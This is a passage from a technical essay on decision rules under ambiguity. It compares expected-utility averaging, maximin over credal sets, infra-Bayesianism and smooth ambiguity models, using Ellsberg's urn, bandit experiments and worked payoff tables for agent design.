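The conclusion also depends on what counts as a good procedure. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare four standards of admissibility and prove that none of the classes of admissible procedures contains another. Under the standard based on dominance, a prior certifies that a procedure is optimal, but under another standard, a procedure without an explicit prior can reach the limit of what is achievable.

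The theorem does have an advantage over Savage's when there may be no fact about which reading is right. As Demski notes, the proof does not assume that the agent is uncertain about the states. It needs only a ranking of the options for each state, so the "states" could be people with different preferences, and the weights would be how much each person counts in a group decision. Readings that disagree about value could be treated the same way.

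### Sticking to a plan

The third argument concerns agents that make several choices in a row. *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* summarises a 1988 paper by the economist Peter Hammond, which considers every finite decision tree, with branches for choices, chance events and facts the agent will learn. Hammond assumes that only consequences matter, so if two trees make the same consequences achievable, the same ones are acceptable in both. He also assumes that what the agent should do at a branch depends only on what lies ahead, that small changes in the odds can't make an acceptable option unacceptable, and that facts that don't affect what the agent receives shouldn't affect its choice. Given some technical conditions, an agent satisfies these assumptions exactly when it maximises expected utility with definite probabilities.

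A maximin agent can fail to carry out its own plan. Suppose it gives k a probability of 0.2 and h a probability of 0.8, with no weights on r1 and r2. It will soon learn whether r2 is true. If r2 is true, the agent gets 10. Otherwise, it must bet on k or r1, and it gets 10 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

Beforehand, a plan to bet on r1 is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because it pays 10 under both readings of h. A plan to bet on k is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, because it pays 0 under r1. The agent therefore plans to bet on r1. Then it learns that r2 is false. The probability of k is now between 0.2, if r1 had all the weight within h, and 1, if r1 had none. If the agent updates every possible weighting, a bet on r1 has a worst case of 0 and a bet on k has a worst case of 2, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on k. An agent with equal weights would give k a probability of 1/3, value the bet on r1 at about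 6.7, and keep to its plan.

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi explains why such reversals are hard to avoid. Carrying out plans and considering only what lies ahead are together equivalent to satisfying the sure-thing principle and updating in the usual way. An agent that violates the principle must therefore sometimes break its plans or let past decisions and lost opportunities affect its choice. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) describes another way out, restricting the sets of probabilities an agent may hold. In the example, the conflict arises because the observation separates the two readings of h. It would not arise if the agent learned only whether h or k was true.

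Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that departing from Savage leads agents to honour sunk costs or avoid information, which most economists would find absurd. The maximin agent above might pay to avoid learning whether r2 is true, so that it could not change its mind. Siniscalchi replies that such an agent still values information, but it also values commitment, sometimes more. The reversal also doesn't guarantee a loss, since betting on k turns out better if k is true. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

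The 2026 post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* proves that an agent maximises expected utility if its choices depend only on the odds of each outcome and it always prefers a successor that would act as it does. But the theorem assumes the odds are given, so it doesn't help an agent that has no odds for r1 and r2.

### Weights when no reading is true

If there is no fact about whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds, a weight of 0.3 on "they count" can't be the probability that they do. One reply draws on Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of the universe. Someone who knows this isn't uncertain about which result will be the real one. Greaves, in *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, proposes that a branch's weight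 is how much the person cares about what happens on it. These weights determine which bets to accept, just as probabilities would. *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* considers a similar view of probability in general, on which all possible worlds are real and a world's probability is how much someone cares about it.

Averaging makes good sense for diamonds. With a weight of 0.3, ten carbon-14 diamonds are worth as much as three ordinary ones. The weight isn't a guess about a hidden fact, so no experiment should change it.

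The idea also gives an answer in Williams's example of Alpha, who is about to enter the Cabinet. Suppose Alpha cares about the reading on which Omega is Alpha to degree c, and about the other reading to degree 1 − c. Investing is worth 100c − 100(1 − c) = 200c − 100, and declining is worth 10c − 90(1 − c) = 100c − 90, so Alpha should invest if c is above 0.1. A large enough payment to Omega would justify investing at any positive c. Alpha therefore responds to how much Omega would receive, unlike an agent that gives both readings a credence of 0.

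Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that someone who knows about all the branches might not value the whole as a weighted sum of its parts. They might, for example, want no branch to go very badly. A designer could feel the same about readings, and prefer a machine that does reasonably well on every sensible definition of diamond to one that does brilliantly on one and fails on another. In the payoff table, that designer would choose C even with equal weights. The caring view shows how averaging can make sense without a true reading, but not that an agent has to average.

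Branches and readings also differ in where their weights come from. Quantum mechanics assigns each branch a weight (its squared amplitude), and Greaves's rational agent cares about branches in proportion to it. An underdetermined hypothesis assigns no weights to its readings, so the designer has to choose them.

### Translating utilities into a new world model

De Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, derives the weights from the structure of the agent's models. An agent has a utility function U over the states of an old model and now believes a new model with different states. De Blanc connects the two with a table of probabilities φ, where φ(j, i) is the degree to which new state i corresponds to old state j. Each new state gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

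U_new(i) = Σ φ(j, i) · U(j), summing over all old states j.

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second table ψ that translates old states into new ones. Each model has a table T of the probabilities of moving between states for each action, and a table S of the probabilities of each observation in each state. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, a program looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σ [D(T₁, ψT₀φ) + D(T₀, φT₁ψ)] + D(S₁, S₀φ) + D(S₀, S₁ψ), summing over actions.

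Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is 0 when the two are identical. The product ψT₀φ means translating a new state into the old model, taking the action there, and translating the result back. A good translation makes this close to what the new model predicts directly.

In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random tables and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs is below. The last column shows an added variation in which the goal is to stand on the third of the four old squares.

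| New square | Corresponds to | Utility, goal at right end | Utility, goal on old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old 2 (0.503) or old 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Old 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent walks to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, it goes to square 4 of the new corridor. But the old third square was one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, and in the new corridor these descriptions refer to squares 4 and 3 respectively. If the programmer meant "two steps from the left end", the agent stands on the wrong square, and neither model contained information that could have revealed the mistake.

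The method can therefore supply weights when no one has any, but these weights measure how similarly the states behave, not what the programmer wanted. The method would probably count carbon-14 diamonds as diamonds, because an old model without neutrons has only one kind of carbon for them to correspond to. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it applies only to a certain class of models and is too slow for large ones. The search also found several local optima, so an agent that stopped at a worse one could end up with different utilities.

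### Payoffs without a common scale

Averaging adds payoffs from different readings, so the payoffs have to be in the same units. This is usually easy when the readings differ only in their predictions, since a death is equally bad whether the epidemic peaks early or late. When they differ over what is valuable, there may be no common unit. According to the summary of Hammond's paper in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit.

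Adding a constant to every payoff under r1 doesn't affect which action the agent picks, because it raises every action's average by the same amount. But changing the unit can affect the choice. Halving every payoff under r1 leaves r1's ranking of actions and gambles unchanged, yet with equal weights it lowers B's average from 4.8 to 2.8 and C's only from 4.2 to 3.4, so the agent switches to C.

An obvious remedy is to rescale each reading so that its best available action is worth 1 and its worst 0, but the agent's choice can then depend on actions it would never take. Leaving k aside, B is worth 1 under r1 and 0 under r2, for an average of 0.5. C is worth 0.4 and 1, for an average of 0.7, so the agent chooses C. Now add a terrible action that scores 0 under r1 and −16 under r2. Scores under r2 now run from −16 to 4, so B's score of 0 rescales to 0.8, while C's score of 4 still rescales to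 1. B's average rises to 0.9 and C's remains 0.7, so the agent switches to B.

Complete class arguments don't need a common scale, because dominance compares payoffs only within a reading. But each weight they produce reflects both how much a reading counts and the size of its units. Someone still has to decide how much value on one reading is worth giving up for a gain on another.

### One large payoff among many losses

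Even with a common scale, one reading can decide the choice against all the others. Suppose that h has ten equally weighted readings and the agent is certain of h. One action has a value of 100 on one reading and −5 on the other nine, for an average of 5.5. Another has a value of 5 on every reading. The averaging agent takes the first action, although it thinks there is a 90% chance that this will turn out worse. If h had an eleventh reading with the same weight, on which the first action also had a value of −5, that action's average would fall to about 4.5 and the agent would take the second.

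One defense of averaging is that someone who accepts many independent gambles with an average gain of 5.5 will probably do better than someone who takes 5 each time. But the readings of one hypothesis don't behave like independent gambles. If the same reading is true every time, an agent that makes this choice 100 times gains 10,000 if one particular reading is true and loses 500 if any of the other nine is true. Repeating the choice doesn't spread the risk, so the agent has to be confident in the weights it gives the readings.

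## Planning for the worst reading: maximin

Maximin needs no weights on the readings of h, but it violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Many thoughtful people also violate it in a famous bet on coloured balls, where they choose as a maximin agent would.

### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random. A person chooses between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV.

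| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No probabilities for the three colours fit both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers I to II must think red more probable than black. If they also prefer IV to III, they must think "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow", and so black more probable than red. A dislike of risk can't explain the choices, because every bet has the same two prizes. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. I and II both pay $0 if the ball is yellow, and III and IV both pay $100. The pairs differ only in this shared payoff, which under the principle shouldn't affect the choice.

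Maximin can explain the choices, but only if the agent takes the minimum over possible compositions of the urn rather than over outcomes. Each composition is a reading, and there are 61, from no black balls to 60. Within each reading, the agent uses ordinary probabilities for the draw, and it judges a bet by its lowest expected utility across the readings. If utility equals dollars, these minimums are about $33, $0, $33 and $67 for the four bets, so the agent chooses I and IV. An agent that compared worst outcomes would be indifferent throughout, because every bet pays either $100 or $0. Ellsberg notes that minimax regret also can't separate the bets in either pair.

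Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put such choices to colleagues, including leading decision theorists, and gave them time to reconsider. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the axioms. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, violated them and stood by their choices.

The choices don't show how pessimistic people are. An agent that was sure the urn held between 29 and 31 black balls would also choose I and IV, since the worst-case chances of winning would be 29/90 for II and 59/90 for III. An agent that considered all 61 compositions would pay nothing for a bet on black, and real people seem less extreme. According to Ellsberg, they act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect it.

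### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Two of the economists who used the cydophines example had earlier worked out which preferences amount to maximin over a set of probability distributions. In Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, an act gives the agent a lottery with known odds in each state of the world. The agent's preferences satisfy six axioms:

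1. The agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
2. Certainty-independence: suppose a random device replaces each of two acts, with the same probability, by a prize that is the same in every state. The agent's preference between the two acts stays the same.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers f to g and g to h, some random mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
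4. Monotonicity: if f gives at least as good a result as g in every state, the agent ranks f at least as high.
5. Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either.
6. The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The unusual axioms, 2 and 5, replace the standard independence axiom, which plays the role of Savage's sure-thing principle in this setting. Standard independence is like axiom 2, except that the device may replace the two acts with any third act, not only a fixed prize.

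A second urn shows why the difference matters. It holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown ratio, and a person is indifferent between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black. If a fair coin chooses the colour, the person wins half the time whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. (Ellsberg points out that people who may pick their own colour can use this trick.) Under standard independence, the person should stay indifferent if each bet is mixed half and half with the bet on red. Mixing the bet on red with itself changes nothing, while mixing the bet on black with it produces the coin flip, so the person should think the coin flip no better than the bet on red. A maximin agent that considers every ratio prefers the coin flip, because its lowest expected payoff is $50, compared with $0 for the bet on red. A fixed prize can't hedge a bet, so axiom 2 doesn't conflict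 with the agent's preference for hedging.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that it ranks f at least as high as g whenever

min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)], taking each minimum over P in C,

and only then. C is a credal set, and each side of the inequality is a lower expectation. If the sixth axiom holds as well, C is unique. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect the result with Wald, who thought minimising the largest expected loss was reasonable when a statistician has no prior distribution or doesn't know it.

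The theorem gives maximin only limited support, because its axioms allow an agent to be cautious about readings it can't weight but don't require it. An ordinary expected-utility agent also satisfies all six axioms, with a set C that contains a single distribution. The axioms also don't determine which distributions belong in C. Nehring (2016) warns that such a representation describes a class of behaviour without explaining it, and discusses Gilboa and Schmeidler's model as an example. If an agent bets as if the first urn held 20 to 40 black balls, an observer who saw only its bets couldn't tell whether it had evidence against the other compositions, or had no such evidence and was less cautious than an agent that considers all 61.

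The theorem also uses one utility function for every state, so it doesn't cover readings that disagree about what is valuable. With such readings, adding a constant to every payoff under one of them can change what a maximin agent chooses. Suppose r1 and r2 in the payoff table are two accounts of what counts as diamond, and we add 10 to every payoff under r2. The actions still differ by the same amounts under r2, so an averaging agent would choose as before. But the worst payoffs inside h are now 0 for A, 10 for B and 4 for C. B is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 and C is still worth 4.2, so the maximin agent switches from C to B. To apply maximin to accounts of value, a designer therefore has to choose a common zero as well as a common unit.

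### From describing people to advising an agent

Ellsberg wrote that he was more interested in whether Savage's axioms predict people's considered choices than in whether people ought to follow them. Even if maximin described people perfectly, a designer would need another reason to build an agent that uses it. People may choose as they do because they suspect a trick, and Ellsberg imagines them wondering whether the experimenter has rigged the urn. An averaging agent could also choose I and IV if it thought someone would fill the urn after seeing its bet.

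A better reason for a designer to use maximin is that it comes with a guarantee. In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that if the true environment is anywhere in the agent's set, the agent will get at least its lower expectation. An agent that averages over the set is an ordinary Bayesian, with guarantees only for environments that its prior covers. Kosoy adds that when the set has infinitely many dimensions, it isn't clear what averaging over it would mean.

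Under the every-other-bit rule, the even-numbered bits are always 0 and the odd-numbered bits are free. A trader sells tickets for 45 cents each that pay $1 if the next odd-numbered bit is 1. An agent that treats the odd-numbered bits as fair coin flips, and has no other hypothesis about them, values a ticket at 50 cents and buys. If only a third of those bits are 1, it loses about 12 cents per ticket, or $35 over 300 tickets. The maximin agent doesn't buy, because it might lose 45 cents, and it wouldn't sell at that price either, so it ends up with $0 on every reading.

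An averaging agent with a better prior would do well here. If it started with many possible biases for the coin, it would soon notice that 1s were rare and begin selling tickets. It would run into trouble if the bits followed a pattern that none of its hypotheses covered. The maximin agent avoids that trouble but gives up profits. If two thirds of the odd-numbered bits were 1, each ticket it declined would have earned about 22 cents on average.

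### A prior over hypotheses and a minimum inside each

An agent that planned for the worst of everything it couldn't rule out would rarely do anything useful. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents due to Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, limits the pessimism by using two levels. The agent has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, and each hypothesis may have many readings without weights. The value of an action is

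V(a) = Σ P(h) · min u(a, r), summing over all hypotheses h and taking each minimum over the readings r of that h.

This formula extends the maximin formula for the payoff table by allowing every hypothesis to have gaps. If the agent has only one hypothesis, the formula reduces to plain maximin.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) explains that the theory is for agents that do not or cannot consider the true environment possible when they start learning. Kosoy told Filan that decision theorists and economists were already using credal sets, and that the new work combined them with reinforcement learning theory. The new work includes an update rule and regret bounds.

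The two levels are equivalent to a single large credal set. Each member of that set takes one reading, or a mixture of readings, from each hypothesis and weights them by the prior. Murphy, the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case, can therefore choose the readings but can't change the prior. In the payoff table, every member gives k a probability of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 between r1 and r2. The choice made for one hypothesis doesn't restrict the choice for another, so the worst member combines the worst reading of each, and the minimum of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the minimums.

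Aryal and colleagues checked their implementation by giving it a single probability distribution, so that there was nothing to take a minimum over. In four simulated problems, the implementation made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses.

### Planning for a stroke

One reader of the posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism objected that nobody chooses a plan by how it would turn out if they had a stroke in the next few seconds. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent wouldn't either, because it assumes the worst only about what it cannot know. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this hypothesis will plan accordingly.

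Suppose that working is worth 10 without a stroke and 0 with one, and that phoning relatives to say goodbye is worth 2 without a stroke and 1 with one. If the agent's only hypothesis is a broad one that allows any probability of a stroke from 0 to 1, the worst case is 0 for working and 1 for phoning, so the agent phones. If its only hypothesis is a narrow one that limits the probability to at most one in a million, working is worth at least 9.99999, so the agent works. If the agent instead gives the narrow hypothesis a probability of 0.95 and the broad one 0.05, it averages the worst cases. Working is then worth about 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, and phoning about 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, so the agent works. It would phone only if the broad hypothesis had a probability above about 8/9.

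This answers the objection for an agent that has a suitable hypothesis and gives it a fair amount of probability. But the agent takes the minimum over whatever its hypotheses leave open, so its pessimism may extend beyond what it "cannot know" to questions that are open only because the designer never included a hypothesis about them.

### Two experiments with slot machines

Aryal and colleagues tested the maximin agent on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms. In the first problem, arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process sets both probabilities before each pull. The maximin agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. It loses at most 0.3 per pull compared with the best choice, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always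 pulls arm 1 can lose 0.5 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and one of those pairs (0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2) favours arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull arm 2, since the average probabilities are 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The experiment therefore shows a danger of arbitrary certainty, but it doesn't show that maximin does better than sensible averaging.

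The maximin agent also never learns in this problem. If arm 1 kept paying 70% of the time and arm 2 only 40%, the agent would keep pulling arm 2 and miss about 300 payouts over 1,000 pulls. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior on the grounds that an opponent could make arm 1 look attractive, then lower its probability when the agent switched. If there is no opponent, the agent needs another hypothesis in which the probabilities stay fixed before it can learn from its pulls.

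In the second experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The maximin agent assigns probabilities to which arm is which but not to whether the world is risky, so it values each arm as if it were in the worse of the two worlds. The Bayesian agents assign a prior probability to the world being risky. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows which arm is which and whether the world is risky.

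| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Maximin | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. The trapped arm's expected reward is then 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 per pull, compared with 0.3 for the other arm, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to expected regret. The median maximin run in mostly risky worlds had one such pull. A hundred such pulls would cause at least one catastrophe 63% of the time, close to the 65% for the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior. That agent apparently kept pulling the trapped arm until it lost 1,000 or the run ended. It did barely better when its greedy choices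 were replaced with Thompson sampling, in which an agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its current probabilities.

The maximin agent matched the well-informed Bayesian in the risky worlds without needing to know how common they were. In the mostly safe worlds, its caution reduced its reward. The better arm yields 0.4 more per pull when there is no trap, and the median maximin run passed it up 99 times out of 100.

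A Bayesian agent could have avoided the trap without an accurate prior. If α is the probability of a risky world, the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10α on average, which is less than 0.3 when α exceeds 0.04. A Bayesian that gave safe and risky worlds equal prior weight would therefore have been as cautious as the maximin agent in both kinds of setting. The 1% prior failed because it was below 4%. Maximin is most useful here to a designer who can't tell whether more or less than 4% of worlds are risky.

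### Which readings belong in the set

Maximin avoids one of averaging's worst problems, which is that the choice can depend on how the readings are described. Splitting r2 into r2a and r2b, which have the same payoffs, changed the equal-weight agent's choice from B to C. The split has no effect on maximin, because listing a payoff twice doesn't change the minimum. Maximin also gives the same result whether an epidemiologist describes the uncertainty as a duration of 2 to 10 days or as a recovery rate of 0.1 to 0.5 per day, because the two ranges contain the same readings and so the same worst case.

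Which readings the set includes does matter. Suppose someone proposes a third reading of h, r3, on which A and B each yield 1 and C yields −5.

| Action | r1 | r2 | r3 | k | Averaging, equal weights | Maximin inside h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | **2.0** |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 4 | **3.7** | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 4 | −5 | 5 | 1.8 | −3.0 |

The equal-weight agent still chooses B. The maximin agent moves from C to A, because C is now worth 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.0. This switch doesn't depend on how plausible r3 is. Any reading on which C yields less than 1.25 would have the same effect, as long as it didn't lower the worst case of A or B. Someone who can add a reading to the maximin agent's list can therefore change its choice without offering any evidence.

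An averaging agent can give r3 little weight. Suppose it gives r1 and r2 weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and so chooses C. If it then adds r3 and shrinks the other two weights in proportion, it still chooses C as long as r3's weight is below about 0.16.

The designer could leave r3 out, but then the guarantee would cover only the remaining readings. If r3 is true, C yields −5, although the agent had counted on at least 4 if h was true. The designer of the probabilistic harm check faced the same dilemma when choosing its threshold.

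Infra-Bayesianism also allows a middle course, in which r3 becomes a separate hypothesis. Suppose r3 gets a probability of 0.01 and h keeps 0.79, with r1 and r2 as its only readings. C is then worth 0.79 × 4 + 0.01 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = 4.11. A is worth 2.01 and B 0.81, so the agent chooses C again. It considers the same possibilities as before but groups them differently.

This requires a probability for r3, which the agent was supposed to lack, but the probability doesn't have to be exact. If r3 has probability p, taken from h's 0.8, C is worth 4.2 − 9p and A is worth 2 + p, so C is better whenever p is below 0.22. A designer may well know that a reading is less than 22% likely without knowing how likely it is. If the designer can't judge even that, as may be the case for two accounts of what people value, r3 has to stay inside h or be dropped.

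### When maximin becomes rejection

If every action has the same worst case under h, then h adds the same amount to the value of each action, so the agent chooses as if it had rejected h, however probable h is. Suppose every action has a value of −10 on the third reading of h. A is then worth 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 10 = −6, B is worth −7.2 and C is worth −7. The agent chooses A, just as it would after rejecting h, even though C beats A on the other two readings. It would still choose A if P(h) were 0.99, because A would be worth −9.8 and C −9.85.

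Each action's worst case can come from a different reading. In the original table, A's worst payoff is 0, on r1, and B's is also 0, on r2. The maximin agent therefore prefers A to B only because of k.

Sometimes an agent should ignore a hypothesis in this way. If a meteor might kill everyone regardless of what anyone does, people deciding what to have for lunch can ignore that possibility. But ignoring a hypothesis is dangerous when it predicts well and only one of its readings is hopeless. Suppose an agent that wants diamonds accepts quantum physics but isn't sure what counts as diamond in it, and admits the reading that nothing does. On that reading every action produces 0 diamonds, and since no reading allows fewer than 0, every action has a worst case of 0. The agent then chooses its actions using only the rivals of quantum physics, such as Arbital's hypothesis that a giant computer made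 of classical atoms is simulating everything the agent sees. Although the designer wanted to be careful about the meaning of "diamond", the agent acts as if it had ruled out quantum physics from the start.

If h is the agent's only hypothesis, maximin gives it no preference between actions with equal worst cases, even when one is clearly better. Suppose one action yields 0 on r1 and 2 on r2, and another yields 0 on r1 and 9 on r2. Both have a worst case of 0, so maximin allows either, although the second is never worse and might be much better. A designer can fix this by having the agent break ties in favour of an action that dominates the other. The fix doesn't help if the first action yields 0.01 on r1, because maximin then ranks it strictly higher.

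A maximin agent never lowered P(h), so it can start using h again once it drops the hopeless reading. It can drop that reading if one of the reading's predictions fails. But no observation counts against the reading that nothing is diamond, so someone would have to tell the agent to stop considering it.

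## Rules between averaging and maximin

In the payoff table, an agent that averages with equal weights chooses B, and a maximin agent chooses C. B yields 10 on r1 and 0 on r2. The averaging agent ignores the spread between these payoffs, while the maximin agent considers only the 0. An agent can also use a rule between these two, in which bad readings count for more than their weights but the worst one doesn't determine the choice by itself.

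### A formula with an adjustable amount of caution

Give the readings weights w(r) that sum to 1, and choose a positive number β (unrelated to the transmission rate in the epidemic model). The value of action a inside h is

m(a) = −β log Σ w(r) · exp(−u(a, r)/β), summing over r in R,

and its overall value is V(a) = P(h) · m(a) + Σ P(k) · u(a, k). The term exp(−u/β) is largest for the lowest payoffs, so bad readings have extra influence on the sum. The logarithm then converts the result back into units of payoff. An action that pays 4 on every reading has m = 4 for any β. As β grows, m approaches the weighted average, and as β approaches 0, m approaches the lowest payoff on any reading with positive weight.

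With equal weights on r1 and r2, the values are:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (averaging) | 2.8 | **4.8** | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.8 | **4.7** | 4.2 |
| 20 | 2.8 | **4.3** | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.8 | **4.2** |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 | **4.2** |
| Near 0 (maximin) | 2.0 | 0.8 | **4.2** |

The agent moves from B to C when β falls below about 16.4.

The same number m(a) is the result of a game in which an opponent picks new weights to minimize the action's expected payoff plus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the old ones. At β = 16.4, the opponent's best move against B is to cut the weight on r1 from 0.5 to about 0.35. This lowers B's expected payoff from 5 to about 3.5 and adds a penalty of about 0.7, so m(B) is about 4.25. Maximin is the case in which changing the weights carries no penalty.

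The agent can now discount far-fetched readings. In the previous section, adding the reading r3, on which C yields −5, made the maximin agent switch from C to A however implausible r3 was. If r1 and r2 share the remaining weight equally, an agent with β = 2 keeps choosing C as long as r3's weight is below about 2%.

In exchange, the agent again needs weights, which are hard to find. If someone splits r2 into two readings and the agent gives all three readings equal weight, C is best at every β. The designer also has to choose β, which is measured in units of payoff, so if every payoff in the table were ten times as large, the switch from B to C would come at β = 164.

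### Separating beliefs from caution

The formula is a special case of the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed for agents that are unsure which probability distribution is right. The agent gives each distribution π a weight μ(π) and ranks an action f by

E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

The smooth ambiguity model computes an action's expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, flattening as payoffs rise, a loss under one distribution outweighs an equal gain under another with the same weight. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/β), the model ranks actions by m(a). Klibanoff and colleagues show that φ takes this exponential form when the agent's dislike of ambiguity is constant, and they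 treat maximin as the extreme case in which that dislike is infinite.

In Ellsberg's urn, a slightly concave φ is enough to explain the usual choices. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to every possible number of black balls. Bets on red and black each win a third of the time on average, so an averaging agent is indifferent between them. But only the bet on black has an unknown chance of winning, so an agent with any strictly concave φ prefers red, without having to act as if the urn held no black balls.

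The set of distributions in maximin reflects both the evidence and the agent's caution. In the smooth model, μ describes what the agent believes and φ describes how much it dislikes ambiguity, so a designer can adjust its beliefs and its caution separately. Klibanoff and colleagues wanted this separation so that economists could ask, for example, how a contract should change if the worker dislikes ambiguity more than the employer but both have the same information.

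Their derivation assumes that the agent can rank bets on which distribution is right. This makes sense for the parameters of an epidemic, since someone could eventually measure them and pay the winner. But nobody could settle a bet on whether the word "diamond" covers carbon-14. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) avoids this assumption by deriving the model from preferences over ordinary acts. It also studies the special case of an agent that believes data could reveal the true distribution, which excludes readings that agree on every possible observation.

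### When every reading may be false

Ellsberg's agent knows that the urn has one of 61 compositions. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses "ambiguity" only for doubt about which model in a set is right, and "misspecification" for the possibility that none of them is. It says that people making decisions about war, health or the economy can rarely be confident that the set contains the right model. An agent smaller than its world has even less reason to be confident of this.

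Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, treat the two doubts separately. They have in mind someone like a policymaker who has several climate models, each with scientific support, and knows that all of them are simplifications. One version of their rule is

V(a) = min over q in Q of −λ log E_q[exp(−u(a)/λ)],

where Q is the set of models and u(a) is the utility of whatever outcome a leads to. The expression resembles m(a), but the expectation is over outcomes within one model, not over models. An imaginary opponent picks a model from Q for free. The opponent can then distort that model's probabilities, at a price of λ per unit of divergence. A low λ means that the agent has little trust in its models.

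Suppose a gamble pays 10 or nothing, and two models put the chance of winning at 0.5 and 0.6. A maximin agent values the gamble at 5 and prefers it to a certain payoff of 4. An agent with λ = 5 also starts from the worse model, but the opponent then lowers the chance of winning from 0.5 to about 0.12. The expected payoff falls to about 1.2, and adding the opponent's penalty for that change, about 1.6, values the gamble at 2.8, so the agent takes the 4. It would take the gamble if λ were above about 12.

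As λ grows without limit, the rule becomes maximin over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, among the rules they consider, only maximin always ranks one action at least as high as another when its expected utility is at least as high under every model in Q. A maximin agent is cautious only about which of its models is right, and acts as if one of them must be. If one event is at least as likely as another under every model, an agent with a finite λ is still willing to bet on the first event rather than the second when the prizes are the same.

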